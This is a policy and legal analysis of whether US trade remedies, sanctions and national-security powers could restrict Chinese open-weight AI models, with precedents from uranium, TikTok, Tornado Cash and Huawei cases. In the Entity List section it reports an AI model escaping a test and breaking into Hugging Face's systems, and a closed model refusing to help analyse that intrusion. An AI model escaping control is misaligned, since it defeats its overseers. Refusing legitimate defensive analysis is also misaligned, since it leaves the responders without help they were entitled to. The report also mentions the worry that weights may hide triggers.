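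The cost per copy is even harder to work out. Each kilogram of graphite uses up materials and electricity, but a developer trains a model once and can then copy it for almost nothing. The cost of one copy therefore depends on how many copies the training cost is spread over. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around 200 million, presumably in dollars. It also cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1, which covers only the reasoning training that DeepSeek added to an existing base model.

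| Training cost | Per copy, 100,000 downloads | Per copy, 10 million downloads |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2,000 | $20 |
| $294,000 | $2.94 | 3 cents |

These figures differ by a factor of about 68,000, and Commerce would have no good way to choose between them. Download counts are unreliable, and Commerce would not know the final total when it set the duty. The duty would also reduce that total, since a $2,000 charge would deter most users, and the calculated cost per download would then rise.

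Commerce would also have to divide the training cost between the free weights and Moonshot's paid service, which uses the same model. If it divided the cost in proportion to revenue, it would assign none to the weights.

Even a precise duty would collect very little. An American cloud company could download K3 once, pay $2,000 and serve a million customers from that copy. If someone put the weights on an American server before the order took effect, nobody would need to import them afterward.

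### Who would bring the case, and who is hurt?

Petitioners must make a "domestic like product", the American product most similar to the import. The petition's supporters must account for at least a quarter of American output of that product, and for more than half of the output of companies that take a side.

If the like product is open-weight models, the American producers include Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that another, the startup Thinking Machines, released its first open-weight model in July. These companies also offer their models as free downloads, so Commerce would struggle to measure a quarter of their output. Some would probably oppose a petition. Shao and Graylin report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has led a public call to support open-source models, which other chief executives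 quickly joined.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have more reason to complain if the like product were all language models. But they mostly sell a service, access to models on their own servers, and the law protects producers of merchandise.

The evidence of harm is the strongest part of the case. The ITC asks whether imports have pushed domestic prices down or prevented increases that would otherwise have happened. American labs had experienced both by August, according to Liu's *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026). OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic had dropped a plan to charge more for Sonnet 5.

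Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less than American ones, according to Axios, though that is the extreme. Shao and Graylin compare cost per task, a fairer measure because some models need many more tokens than others for the same task. They cite the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed DeepSeek V4 Flash one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna on its Intelligence Index. V4 Flash still cost 60% less per task after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. If that cut reduced Luna's cost per task by the same proportion, Luna had previously cost more than twelve times as much as V4 Flash.

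American companies in the middle of the market may be suffering most. They are too expensive to compete with free Chinese models and not good enough to charge frontier prices, a position that Bloomberg calls a "death zone", according to The Next Web's *The 'death zone'* (2026). Chinese models are also gaining users. In May, OpenRouter's customers used about as many tokens from the top Chinese labs' models as from the top American labs' models, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

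Petitioners would also have to show that the injury happened "by reason of" the imports, and the evidence for that is mixed because price is only part of the models' appeal. The China analyst Sam Bresnick told Fortune that "cost and fine-tunability" drive adoption, since engineers can adapt downloaded weights to their own needs. A duty on Qwen would not let Airbnb download Claude. American open-weight models can also be downloaded and adapted, but according to Bot Mutiny, the best of them came tenth in a ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

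Much of the price competition also comes from American sellers. bturtel points out that companies such as DeepInfra and Cerebras run Chinese models in US data centres. The ITC would have to decide whether OpenAI is losing business to imports or to an American company with cheaper computing.

Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge that American labs can still charge a premium for their newest models. That alone would not defeat a petition, since the law has barred the ITC since 2015 from ruling out injury merely because an industry is profitable. But it suggests that companies in the middle of the market have a stronger claim than the leading labs.

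### Paid access and the uranium case

Unlike the free weights, Moonshot's paid API has customers and a price for each token. Commerce could compare that price with a calculated cost to get a percentage dumping margin, as in an ordinary case. But American anti-dumping law, like the WTO's rules, covers goods ("foreign merchandise") and not services.

The line between goods and services is not always clear, as in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Eurodif S. A.* (2009). American power companies sent natural uranium and cash to a French company, Eurodif, and received enriched uranium. Their contracts described this as buying enrichment services, but Commerce decided that they were buying uranium. Eurodif did not keep each customer's uranium separate, so the power companies got back material that had probably never belonged to them. Commerce also reasoned that enrichment accounted for about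 60% of the enriched uranium's value and that Eurodif controlled the whole process.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Commerce's decision. Justice David Souter wrote that officials could look past the wording of a contract to the economic reality. For example, someone who brings cash and dirty shirts to a laundry is clearly buying cleaning, while someone who brings cash and sand to a chip maker is clearly buying chips.

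An API call has something in common with the chips. The customer supplies a short question, Moonshot controls everything after that, and the model provides nearly all the value of the answer. If a programmer asks K3 to write software, Commerce could say that the programmer is buying software.

But the power companies received a physical product, and everyone agreed that enriched uranium was merchandise. K3 returns text written for one customer, which courts would probably see as closer to hiring a programmer abroad. *Eurodif* also relied on *Chevron* deference. The ruling still stands even though that doctrine has ended, but Commerce could not expect the same deference if it tried to stretch "merchandise" to cover answers from a server.

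The bearings case suggests another way to price imported weights. NSK's American subsidiary made finished bearings from imported parts, and Commerce calculated a price for the parts by subtracting the cost of the American work from the price of the bearings. If Moonshot had an American subsidiary that ran K3 for paying customers, Commerce might similarly subtract the cost of chips and electricity from the subsidiary's revenue. But Commerce uses this method when the importer and exporter are related, and Airbnb and DeepInfra are independent of the Chinese developers.

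### Could a countervailing duty work?

Commerce could start an anti-subsidy case without a sale or a home-market price. The law covers merchandise that is "imported, or sold" for import, so a free product can qualify if it counts as merchandise. Commerce has to show that a government or public body made a financial contribution, that it benefited the producer, and that it was specific, meaning that the government directed it to particular companies, industries or regions.

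There is evidence of state support for Chinese AI, but much of it is general. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner wrote that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. They also argue that China's controls on moving money abroad keep household savings in state-owned banks, which gives the government a large pool of cheap capital.

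The vouchers would be the easiest subsidy to prove. The benefit is the amount the developer saves, and a scheme open only to AI companies would count as specific. If vouchers covered 20 to 50% of a $200 million training bill, the benefit would be $40 million to $100 million. Spread over 100,000 downloads, that is $400 to $1,000 a copy, and over 10 million downloads it is $4 to $10. Any cap on the vouchers would reduce the benefit.

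Investments by state funds are harder to challenge because they count as a benefit only if the terms are better than those private investors would have offered. Private investors have also backed Moonshot. Cheap credit throughout the economy would fail the specificity test unless Commerce could show that banks favoured AI developers.

China's largest subsidies go to its chip industry, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from the German research institute MERICS. Commerce can count subsidies to a supplier only if they make the final product cheaper to produce, and the chip subsidies may not have done that for K3. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right, at least some of K3's computing did not depend on Chinese chips. DeepSeek is a difficult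 target too, since Kotasthane and colleagues know of no evidence that the Chinese state contributed to its breakthrough.

Commerce usually calculates a subsidy's benefit as a percentage of the company's sales. It could do this for Moonshot, which has revenue from its paid service. For example, a $40 million benefit on $400 million of sales would give a rate of 10%. But a 10% duty on a free download would be zero, and a fixed charge per download would run into the same counting and copying problems as an anti-dumping duty.

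### Why do Chinese labs give their models away?

State support is only one explanation for the free releases. A seller's motives are mostly irrelevant under anti-dumping law, but they matter for a claim of predatory pricing, which depends on whether the seller can expect to recover its losses.

Giving a model away costs less if training it was cheap. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, has said that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies. Some of the saving may come from distilling American models, but some comes from better engineering. Chinese labs rely heavily on designs that activate only part of the model for each token, and Moonshot has developed its own method for handling very long texts, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

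Shao and Graylin believe that American chip controls pushed Chinese companies towards openness. A lab without enough advanced chips to serve the world can publish its weights and let foreign cloud companies do the computing. Kotasthane and colleagues reply that Alibaba has the most cloud computing of any Chinese company and is also the most prolific publisher of open weights, while smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to charge for access first. This is a good objection to chip limits as a general explanation, but the limits could still matter for a startup like Moonshot, which can't rent out a cloud of its own.

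Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has given a more commercial reason. In March 2024 he said that publishing weights would probably be irrational for the market leader but made more sense for companies that were behind. By August 2025 Moonshot had published K2, an earlier model, and Yang said openness helped it find customers, such as startups that could build specialised legal tools on it. New companies in many industries give products away to win users.

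Alibaba can also make money by selling the computing power to run its models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for AI. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the September 2025 quarter, partly because developers were running free Qwen models on its paid servers. Companies without a cloud business have a less certain future. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes several strategies for turning open models into revenue and concludes that the long-term viability of these strategies is uncertain.

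These motives can coexist with state support, which may allow the loss-making companies to continue. A trade case would have to separate the two, and there is too little published evidence to do that.

### Subsidy and competition laws that cover services

The European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation covers subsidies that ordinary trade remedies miss. It has applied since July 2023 to services as well as goods. The European Commission can open an investigation on its own initiative if it suspects that foreign state money is distorting competition in the EU. Much like Commerce, it has to identify a benefit and show that the support was limited to certain companies or industries, but it doesn't need a customs entry or a complaint from an injured industry. In April 2024, Commission officials inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners.

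Moonshot's paid API would fit this law well if the Commission could prove the subsidies. Free weights are a less certain case, because the law requires the company to be engaged in an economic activity in the EU. The Commission might argue that the weights meet this requirement because they advertise the paid service.

The available penalties are poorly suited to open models. The Commission can order a company to repay a subsidy or reduce its market presence. It can also order the company to publish its research results or license what it developed with the subsidy on fair terms, but an open-weight lab has already done much of that. A company with no European assets could ignore a fine. The United States has no equivalent law.

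American antitrust law on predatory pricing is closer to what the commentators mean by dumping, and it also covers services. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled that the price must be below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost, and that the seller must have a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later by charging more than a competitive price (recoupment). The Antidumping Act of 1916 separately prohibited imports priced to destroy an American industry, but Congress repealed it in 2004 after the WTO ruled against it.

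Free weights might not meet even the condition that the price be below cost, because courts often look at the cost of supplying one more unit, and one more download costs Moonshot almost nothing. An API price below the cost of the computing would be easier to challenge.

Recoupment is the greater obstacle. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss. The Supreme Court found the theory implausible, partly because the Japanese companies were still far from controlling the market. A claim against the Chinese labs would face similar doubts, since the labs compete fiercely with each other. By early 2026 Chinese regulators had registered 820 language models, although the industry has since begun to consolidate.

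Chinese developers may still try to charge more later. The House committees believe this has already begun, citing the new licence terms for large commercial users. Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to start restricting foreign access to the best models around late 2028, perhaps by delaying the free release of weights so that companies can sell access first.

To recover their losses this way, the labs would need customers who can't easily leave. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Bturtel argues that lock-in does not exist, because a developer can often swap models by changing one setting. Customers would also keep the weights they had already downloaded, so Moonshot could not charge much for a new model unless it was clearly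 better than the free K3.

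## Which national-security powers could bar a foreign model?

The Commerce Department's ICTS rules are the best fit. They cover software that arrives over the internet, and they let Commerce ban the use of a product as well as its import, so they could apply to a free download. But the rules are based on a law that exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked a ban on TikTok.

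Sanctions could cut off a Chinese company's paid service, but they might not apply to weights it has already published. The Entity List, which officials and journalists often mention, controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it.

### How the ICTS rules work

President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019, during the dispute over Huawei's network equipment. The order prohibits a transaction in information and communications technology if Commerce, after consulting other agencies, finds that the technology comes from a company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Commerce must also find that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security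 Policy* (Sherman, 2026) lists Commerce's original foreign adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The definitions solve most of the problems that the older import laws have with files. According to eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions*, "importation" means bringing foreign technology into the United States by any means, "including via electronic transmission". Transactions also include acquiring, installing, using and dealing in the technology, and "dealing in" covers receiving and licensing it. A DoorDash engineer who downloads Qwen imports and acquires software, and DoorDash uses it every time the model runs. Commerce could therefore prohibit future use of a copy that is already in the country.

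Commerce also wouldn't have to prove that Beijing controls Moonshot, because the rules cover any company with its headquarters in China.

The rules' legal authority is less certain for open weights. It comes from IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions, which covers property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals "has any interest" (Federal Register, 2024). Alibaba clearly has an interest in its own API. Its interest in the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers is weaker, but it still claims the copyright and licenses the model to Airbnb. Courts have usually read "any interest" broadly.

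Commerce can act against one company's products or a whole class of products. In a single case, it reviews the transaction, consults other agencies and issues an Initial Determination. The companies have 30 days to contest it or offer changes that would reduce the risk. After a second round of consultation, Commerce issues a Final Determination that prohibits the transaction or allows it on conditions, normally within 180 days of starting the review. CustomsMobile's *§ 791.100* lists classified intelligence among the information Commerce may consider, so a company may never see the main evidence against it. Anyone who wilfully violates a prohibition faces up to 20 years in prison.

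A rule for a class of products takes longer because the public can comment on it. Commerce first asked for comments on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars in March 2024, proposed a rule that September and finished it in January 2025. The rule prohibits certain software from model year 2027 and certain hardware from model year 2030. According to Sherman, the ICTS powers had been used only twice by February 2026, for this rule and for the 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

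Sherman also reports that the administration pushed out two key officials from the ICTS office in January 2026. A rule on AI models would need more technical staff than the car rule did, because a model's origins are often undocumented, while car parts have suppliers and part numbers.

### What a rule on models would have to define

The car rule is the nearest precedent, and Commerce exempted open-source software from it. The exemption covers software whose complete source code anyone can read, change and redistribute, unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not released the result. Open weights don't clearly qualify, because weights are not readable source code. But if Commerce applied a similar exemption to models, a researcher could use the public version of Qwen, while Airbnb's private, customised version would be banned.

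Commerce also exempted older car software that Chinese and Russian companies had stopped maintaining. A similar exemption would let every existing copy of K3 stay in use, because Moonshot cannot alter the weights once someone else has downloaded them.

A ban would be hardest to apply to derivatives. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Reuters news agency, says it has "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses, and regulators would have to specify whether that exempts the model.

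Senators have proposed a defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 that would restrict "derivative models", for the Defense Department only. According to Zhou, these are models that developers have substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. The bill had not become law in October. Its definition would prevent developers from avoiding the restriction by renaming a model, but it would also cover American products. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models, released in 2025, would be restricted on two counts, because they started from Qwen and learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

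The word "substantially" would also be hard to apply. American developers often use Chinese models to generate some of their training data, and Qwen might have produced anywhere from 1% to 60% of a given model's data. Commerce could set a percentage, but only the developer would know the actual share.

Commerce would also need to find that the model poses a risk. Kaspersky's antivirus programs had deep access to customers' computers and received regular updates from the company. K3 on an American server receives no updates from Moonshot and, if the operator has set it up properly, sends nothing to China. The remaining worry is that training has left something harmful in the weights, such as a hidden trigger or a tendency to write insecure code. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee concluded in November that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations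 may not detect. This concern is reasonable but awkward as legal evidence, because the same could be true of any model and Commerce would be relying partly on what testers hadn't found.

The order's third kind of risk, an "unacceptable" risk to national security, is broad enough that a court would probably accept a well-documented case. Commerce could make that case more easily by targeting particular uses, such as controlling power grids, where a small chance of a hidden flaw matters more.

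### Sanctions under IEEPA

The president can also use IEEPA directly. He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad. He can then block a foreign company's property and prohibit transactions with it, usually by having the Treasury add the company to its sanctions list.

Sanctions on Moonshot would stop Americans from paying for its API or negotiating a commercial licence for K3. App stores would have to drop its app, and Hugging Face would probably have to close Moonshot's account. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 directs the president to sanction foreigners responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets. To use it in response to complaints about distillation, the government would have to treat distillation as trade-secret theft.

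It is less clear that sanctions would stop Airbnb or DeepInfra from running weights they already had. The closest case is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), about Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The Treasury had sanctioned it, saying North Korean hackers used it to launder money. Tornado Cash runs partly on blockchain programs that nobody, not even their authors, can change or switch off. A federal appeals court ruled that these programs were not property under IEEPA because no one could own them or keep others from using them, so the Treasury couldn't block them.

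Published weights resemble Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs in that Moonshot can't recall them. But K3's licence reserves some uses, and Moonshot could in principle sue a company that ignored the terms, a right Tornado Cash's developers had given up. (Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, since a training process rather than a person sets the numbers.) Oddly, a developer with a restrictive licence therefore has a clearer property interest for the Treasury to block than one that gives its model away without conditions.

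The president can't use IEEPA to put a tariff on Chinese models. Hickey's *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (2026) reports that on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the law does not authorise tariffs. The president had used it to impose tariffs the year before, after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Court distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which IEEPA grants, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress, according to Paul, Weiss's *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

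The ruling left in place the power to prohibit transactions, so the president may ban Moonshot's API but may not impose a 10% duty on it.

### Are weights "informational materials"?

IEEPA has an exception, the Berman Amendment, that could protect model weights. Congress added it in 1988, after officials had seized foreign books and magazines under sanctions laws, and broadened it in 1994. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress listed examples, including publications, films, photographs, tapes, CD-ROMs and artworks, but did not limit the exception to them.

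The exception became relevant in 2020, when Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese apps, the video platform TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. Commerce planned to remove TikTok from American app stores and then prohibit companies from hosting it. In September Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to begin. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, blocked the hosting ban in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by three people who made videos on TikTok. In December Nichols blocked the rest of the restrictions, including the hosting ban.

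The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos. Both judges rejected this, finding that TikTok's videos were informational materials and that banning the services that carried them would indirectly stop Americans from exchanging them with people abroad. In the WeChat case, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco also blocked the restrictions, but on free-speech grounds rather than under the Berman Amendment. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the amendment's exception.

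None of the three judges had to decide whether software itself is informational material, and no court appears to have decided whether weights are. The text gives a challenger a good initial argument that they are. Weights are published information in a plain sense, and Congress included CD-ROMs, which often carry software. Researchers also download weights to study them, much as they would a data set.

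The government's best reply is that the examples are things people read, watch or look at, whereas a company downloads weights to make a machine do something. The Treasury already takes a similar view in its Iran sanctions, where the exemption for informational materials does not cover exports of software subject to American export controls. Treating every digital file as "information" would also go too far, because the president couldn't then use IEEPA to stop the import of any software, and the bans on Kaspersky's programs and Chinese car software would both be unlawful.

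A court would probably look at what the ban prevents. The government should have a stronger argument against a company that runs K3 as a customer-service agent than against a university that wants to examine the model's weights. That favours restricting particular uses over banning downloads.

The exemption may not protect answers from a hosted model. The Treasury has long held that the exemption covers only materials "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. K3's weights meet that test, but an API answer is generated only after the customer asks for it. If courts accepted the Treasury's view, sanctions on the API would be safer from legal challenge than a ban on the weights.

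The exception almost certainly binds the ICTS rules too. The Berman Amendment limits the authority that IEEPA grants the president, and Commerce can't receive more authority than the president has. The Department of Commerce's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule* cites IEEPA as a legal basis, and the 2020 TikTok order built on the same emergency that Executive Order 13873 declared. Commerce could argue that it was prohibiting use, which the exception doesn't mention. But the courts rejected the government's comparable argument about business services in the TikTok cases because the exception also covers indirect restrictions.

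Whether a court blocked a ban early would matter as much as its final ruling. Lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs in 2025 but let them stay in force until the Supreme Court decided, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Judges blocked the 2020 bans at the start, so they never took effect. A challenger to a model ban would want a similar early order, since companies would otherwise have to remove their Chinese models and might not bring them back even if the challenger won.

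### The Entity List and the case of Zhipu

Commerce also manages the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software and technology. Being listed can severely harm a company that depends on American chips. But the list restricts exports to the company, and an American who downloads a file from that company isn't exporting anything.

The clearest example is Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai. Commerce added it to the Entity List in January 2025, saying its AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu kept publishing models. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model treated the request as attempted hacking and refused. Hugging Face then downloaded Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and ran it on its own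 machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Hugging Face needed no licence because it sent nothing to Zhipu.

The House committees cite an American developer's finding that, by September, Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US standards agency NIST called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for twenty months, but the listing had not stopped it from improving its models or kept their weights out of the United States.

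Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes the Entity List as a way to "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". The Zhipu case contradicts this, at least for downloads. A listing might still have an indirect effect, because cautious legal departments may avoid a listed company, and a customer who sent controlled technical data to Zhipu's API would be making an export. Just Security calls the plan to use export controls against imported models "puzzling".

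Export controls work much better on models that run on American servers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide.

The list can still make it harder for Chinese labs to train their next models. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. It cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips and says it will fight the listing, which does not stop Americans from downloading Qwen.

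DeepSeek was nearly added to the list in 2025. An interagency committee approved adding it, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Listing normally follows such an approval, but the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Judging by Zhipu's case, listing DeepSeek would have done little to reduce American use of R1.

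### Senator Hawley's bill

Congress could avoid the Berman Amendment, because the amendment limits only the president's powers under IEEPA. Congress took this route with TikTok in 2024, when it passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much broader measure for AI in January 2025, days after R1 reached the top of the American app charts. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also ban exports of AI technology to China, joint research with many Chinese institutions and investment in Chinese AI. Violations of the import ban would carry the penalties of American export-control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill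 has not become law.

Hawley's wording would avoid the main difficulty in *ClearCorrect*, because a ban on importing "technology" doesn't depend on whether a file is an "article". Customs has also treated delivery over the internet as importation since 1998. Downloading K3 would therefore probably violate the law, and a hobbyist who downloaded it from Hugging Face could be committing a serious crime.

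The bill would be too broad because "intellectual property" developed in China could include training methods, and American labs have learned from the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish. It would also be too narrow because a ban on importing doesn't cover copies that arrived before the deadline. An American company could download every Chinese model during the 180 days and keep using them, although the research provisions might limit its dealings with the developers. The ICTS rules don't have this gap because they cover use.

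### The plans of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration considered most of these powers in 2025 and then set them aside. Axios, citing unnamed sources close to the administration, described four plans.

| Plan in 2025 | What it would have done | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List | Require licences for exports to them | DeepSeek approved but not added |
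| Security advisory from the NSA and the White House cyber office | Discourage American companies from using Chinese models | The NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026 |
| Executive order on hosting | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Not issued |
| Draft Commerce rules on supply chains | Restrict Chinese open-source models | Not issued |

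The draft Commerce rules were probably ICTS rules, since Axios reports that they relied on the department's authority to secure domestic supply chains. Commerce circulated them inside the government in the summer of 2025. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four plans.

The executive order on hosting was the most inventive of the four. It would have put the burden on American companies, which have assets and can pay damages, without restricting downloads. But no company can honestly guarantee the security of any large model, so cautious hosts might have treated the order as a ban.

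Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. By then some opponents of restrictions had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials who favoured restrictions had gained influence. According to OODA Loop, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the government might also pressure companies that use Chinese models, and compared the models to counterfeit goods. The comparison is loose, because customs officers seize counterfeits for carrying someone else's trademark, while Moonshot sells K3 under its own name.

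A group of 179 companies quickly wrote to the administration to oppose restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them, according to Just Security. Anthropic did not sign, saying it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of asking the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Both sides had money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese labs, while many of the letter's signatories build products on those labs' models.

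One person Axios interviewed expected pressure instead of a ban, through procurement rules, threats of listing and public criticism of companies that use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, similarly thought officials could create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He warned that scaring away the big cloud companies would only send startups to "sketchier providers".

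Events since then have mostly followed that prediction. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. It covers closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. On 15 November Commerce issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule aims to stop companies from using cloud services to get around chip export limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It could slow a Chinese lab's training but doesn't stop Americans from downloading the lab's models.

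In November, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was to discourage use of the models without angering the industry or Beijing. The people who described the idea didn't know whether it would become a formal rule.

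Even the House committees did not ask for a general ban. Their 12 recommendations, published on 20 November, include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Commerce could probably impose the infrastructure restriction under the ICTS rules without a new law, but as of early December 2026 it had not proposed doing so.

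## What did the bans on Huawei, DJI and Kaspersky achieve?

The bans blocked new products fairly well but did much less about the ones Americans already had. Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from small carriers' networks will cost about $5 billion, and by June 2026 fewer than half of the projects were complete. Owners of DJI drones can still fly them. The 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software worked faster because the program is of little use without constant updates from the company. Moonshot's paid service also depends on the company, but downloaded model weights do not.

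### Huawei and ZTE

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report on AI. Congress acted six years later with Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese camera and radio makers Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from hiring contractors that use such equipment as a substantial part of any system, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government.

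Section 889 works through declarations. Companies that bid for federal work state whether they provide or use the equipment, and a contractor that later finds some must report the brand and model number within one business day. A May 2026 notice in the Federal Register puts the annual burden at 1.84 million hours for about 988,000 respondents, or a little under two hours each. Declarations don't depend on an import or a sale, so they would suit downloaded models better than a customs measure would. A contractor could declare that it runs Qwen, for example. But contractors might not know that a product uses a Chinese model, because models don't always carry their maker's name as a Huawei router does. Cursor's customers had no label to tell them that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model.

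Section 889 affects only companies that want federal contracts. The wider ban came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks and devices that emit radio signals. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. Under a 2020 law, the FCC keeps the Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It can add a product only after Congress or a national-security agency finds that risk. The first list, in March 2021, included all five companies, and in November 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new equipment on the list.

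The FCC left its earlier authorisations in place, so importers could keep bringing in older models for nearly four years, as the drone news site DroneXL (2026) pointed out. The FCC closed that gap in June 2026 with its order *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). It agreed with a Washington think tank that the older models were often functionally identical to the banned ones. For most of those four years, then, the ban had depended on when a product was approved, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. The order took effect on 16 July, almost 14 years after the House warning.

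The order still has large gaps. Hikvision and Dahua cameras are on the list only for uses such as public safety and guarding government buildings, so a shop can still buy an older model. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's 2022 rules but threw out its definition of "critical infrastructure". Until the FCC adopts a new one, importers can also sell the older cameras for guarding power stations and similar sites. Anyone who already has the equipment may keep using it.

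### Paying carriers to remove the equipment

The 2020 law also created a programme, usually known as "rip and replace", that pays smaller carriers to remove and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress gave it $1.9 billion in December 2020, but the carriers' approved costs came to $4.98 billion, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion. Congress took four years to cover the gap, and in March 2025 the FCC borrowed the $3.08 billion from the Treasury. It repaid the loan in September 2026 after an auction of radio spectrum drew winning bids of $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

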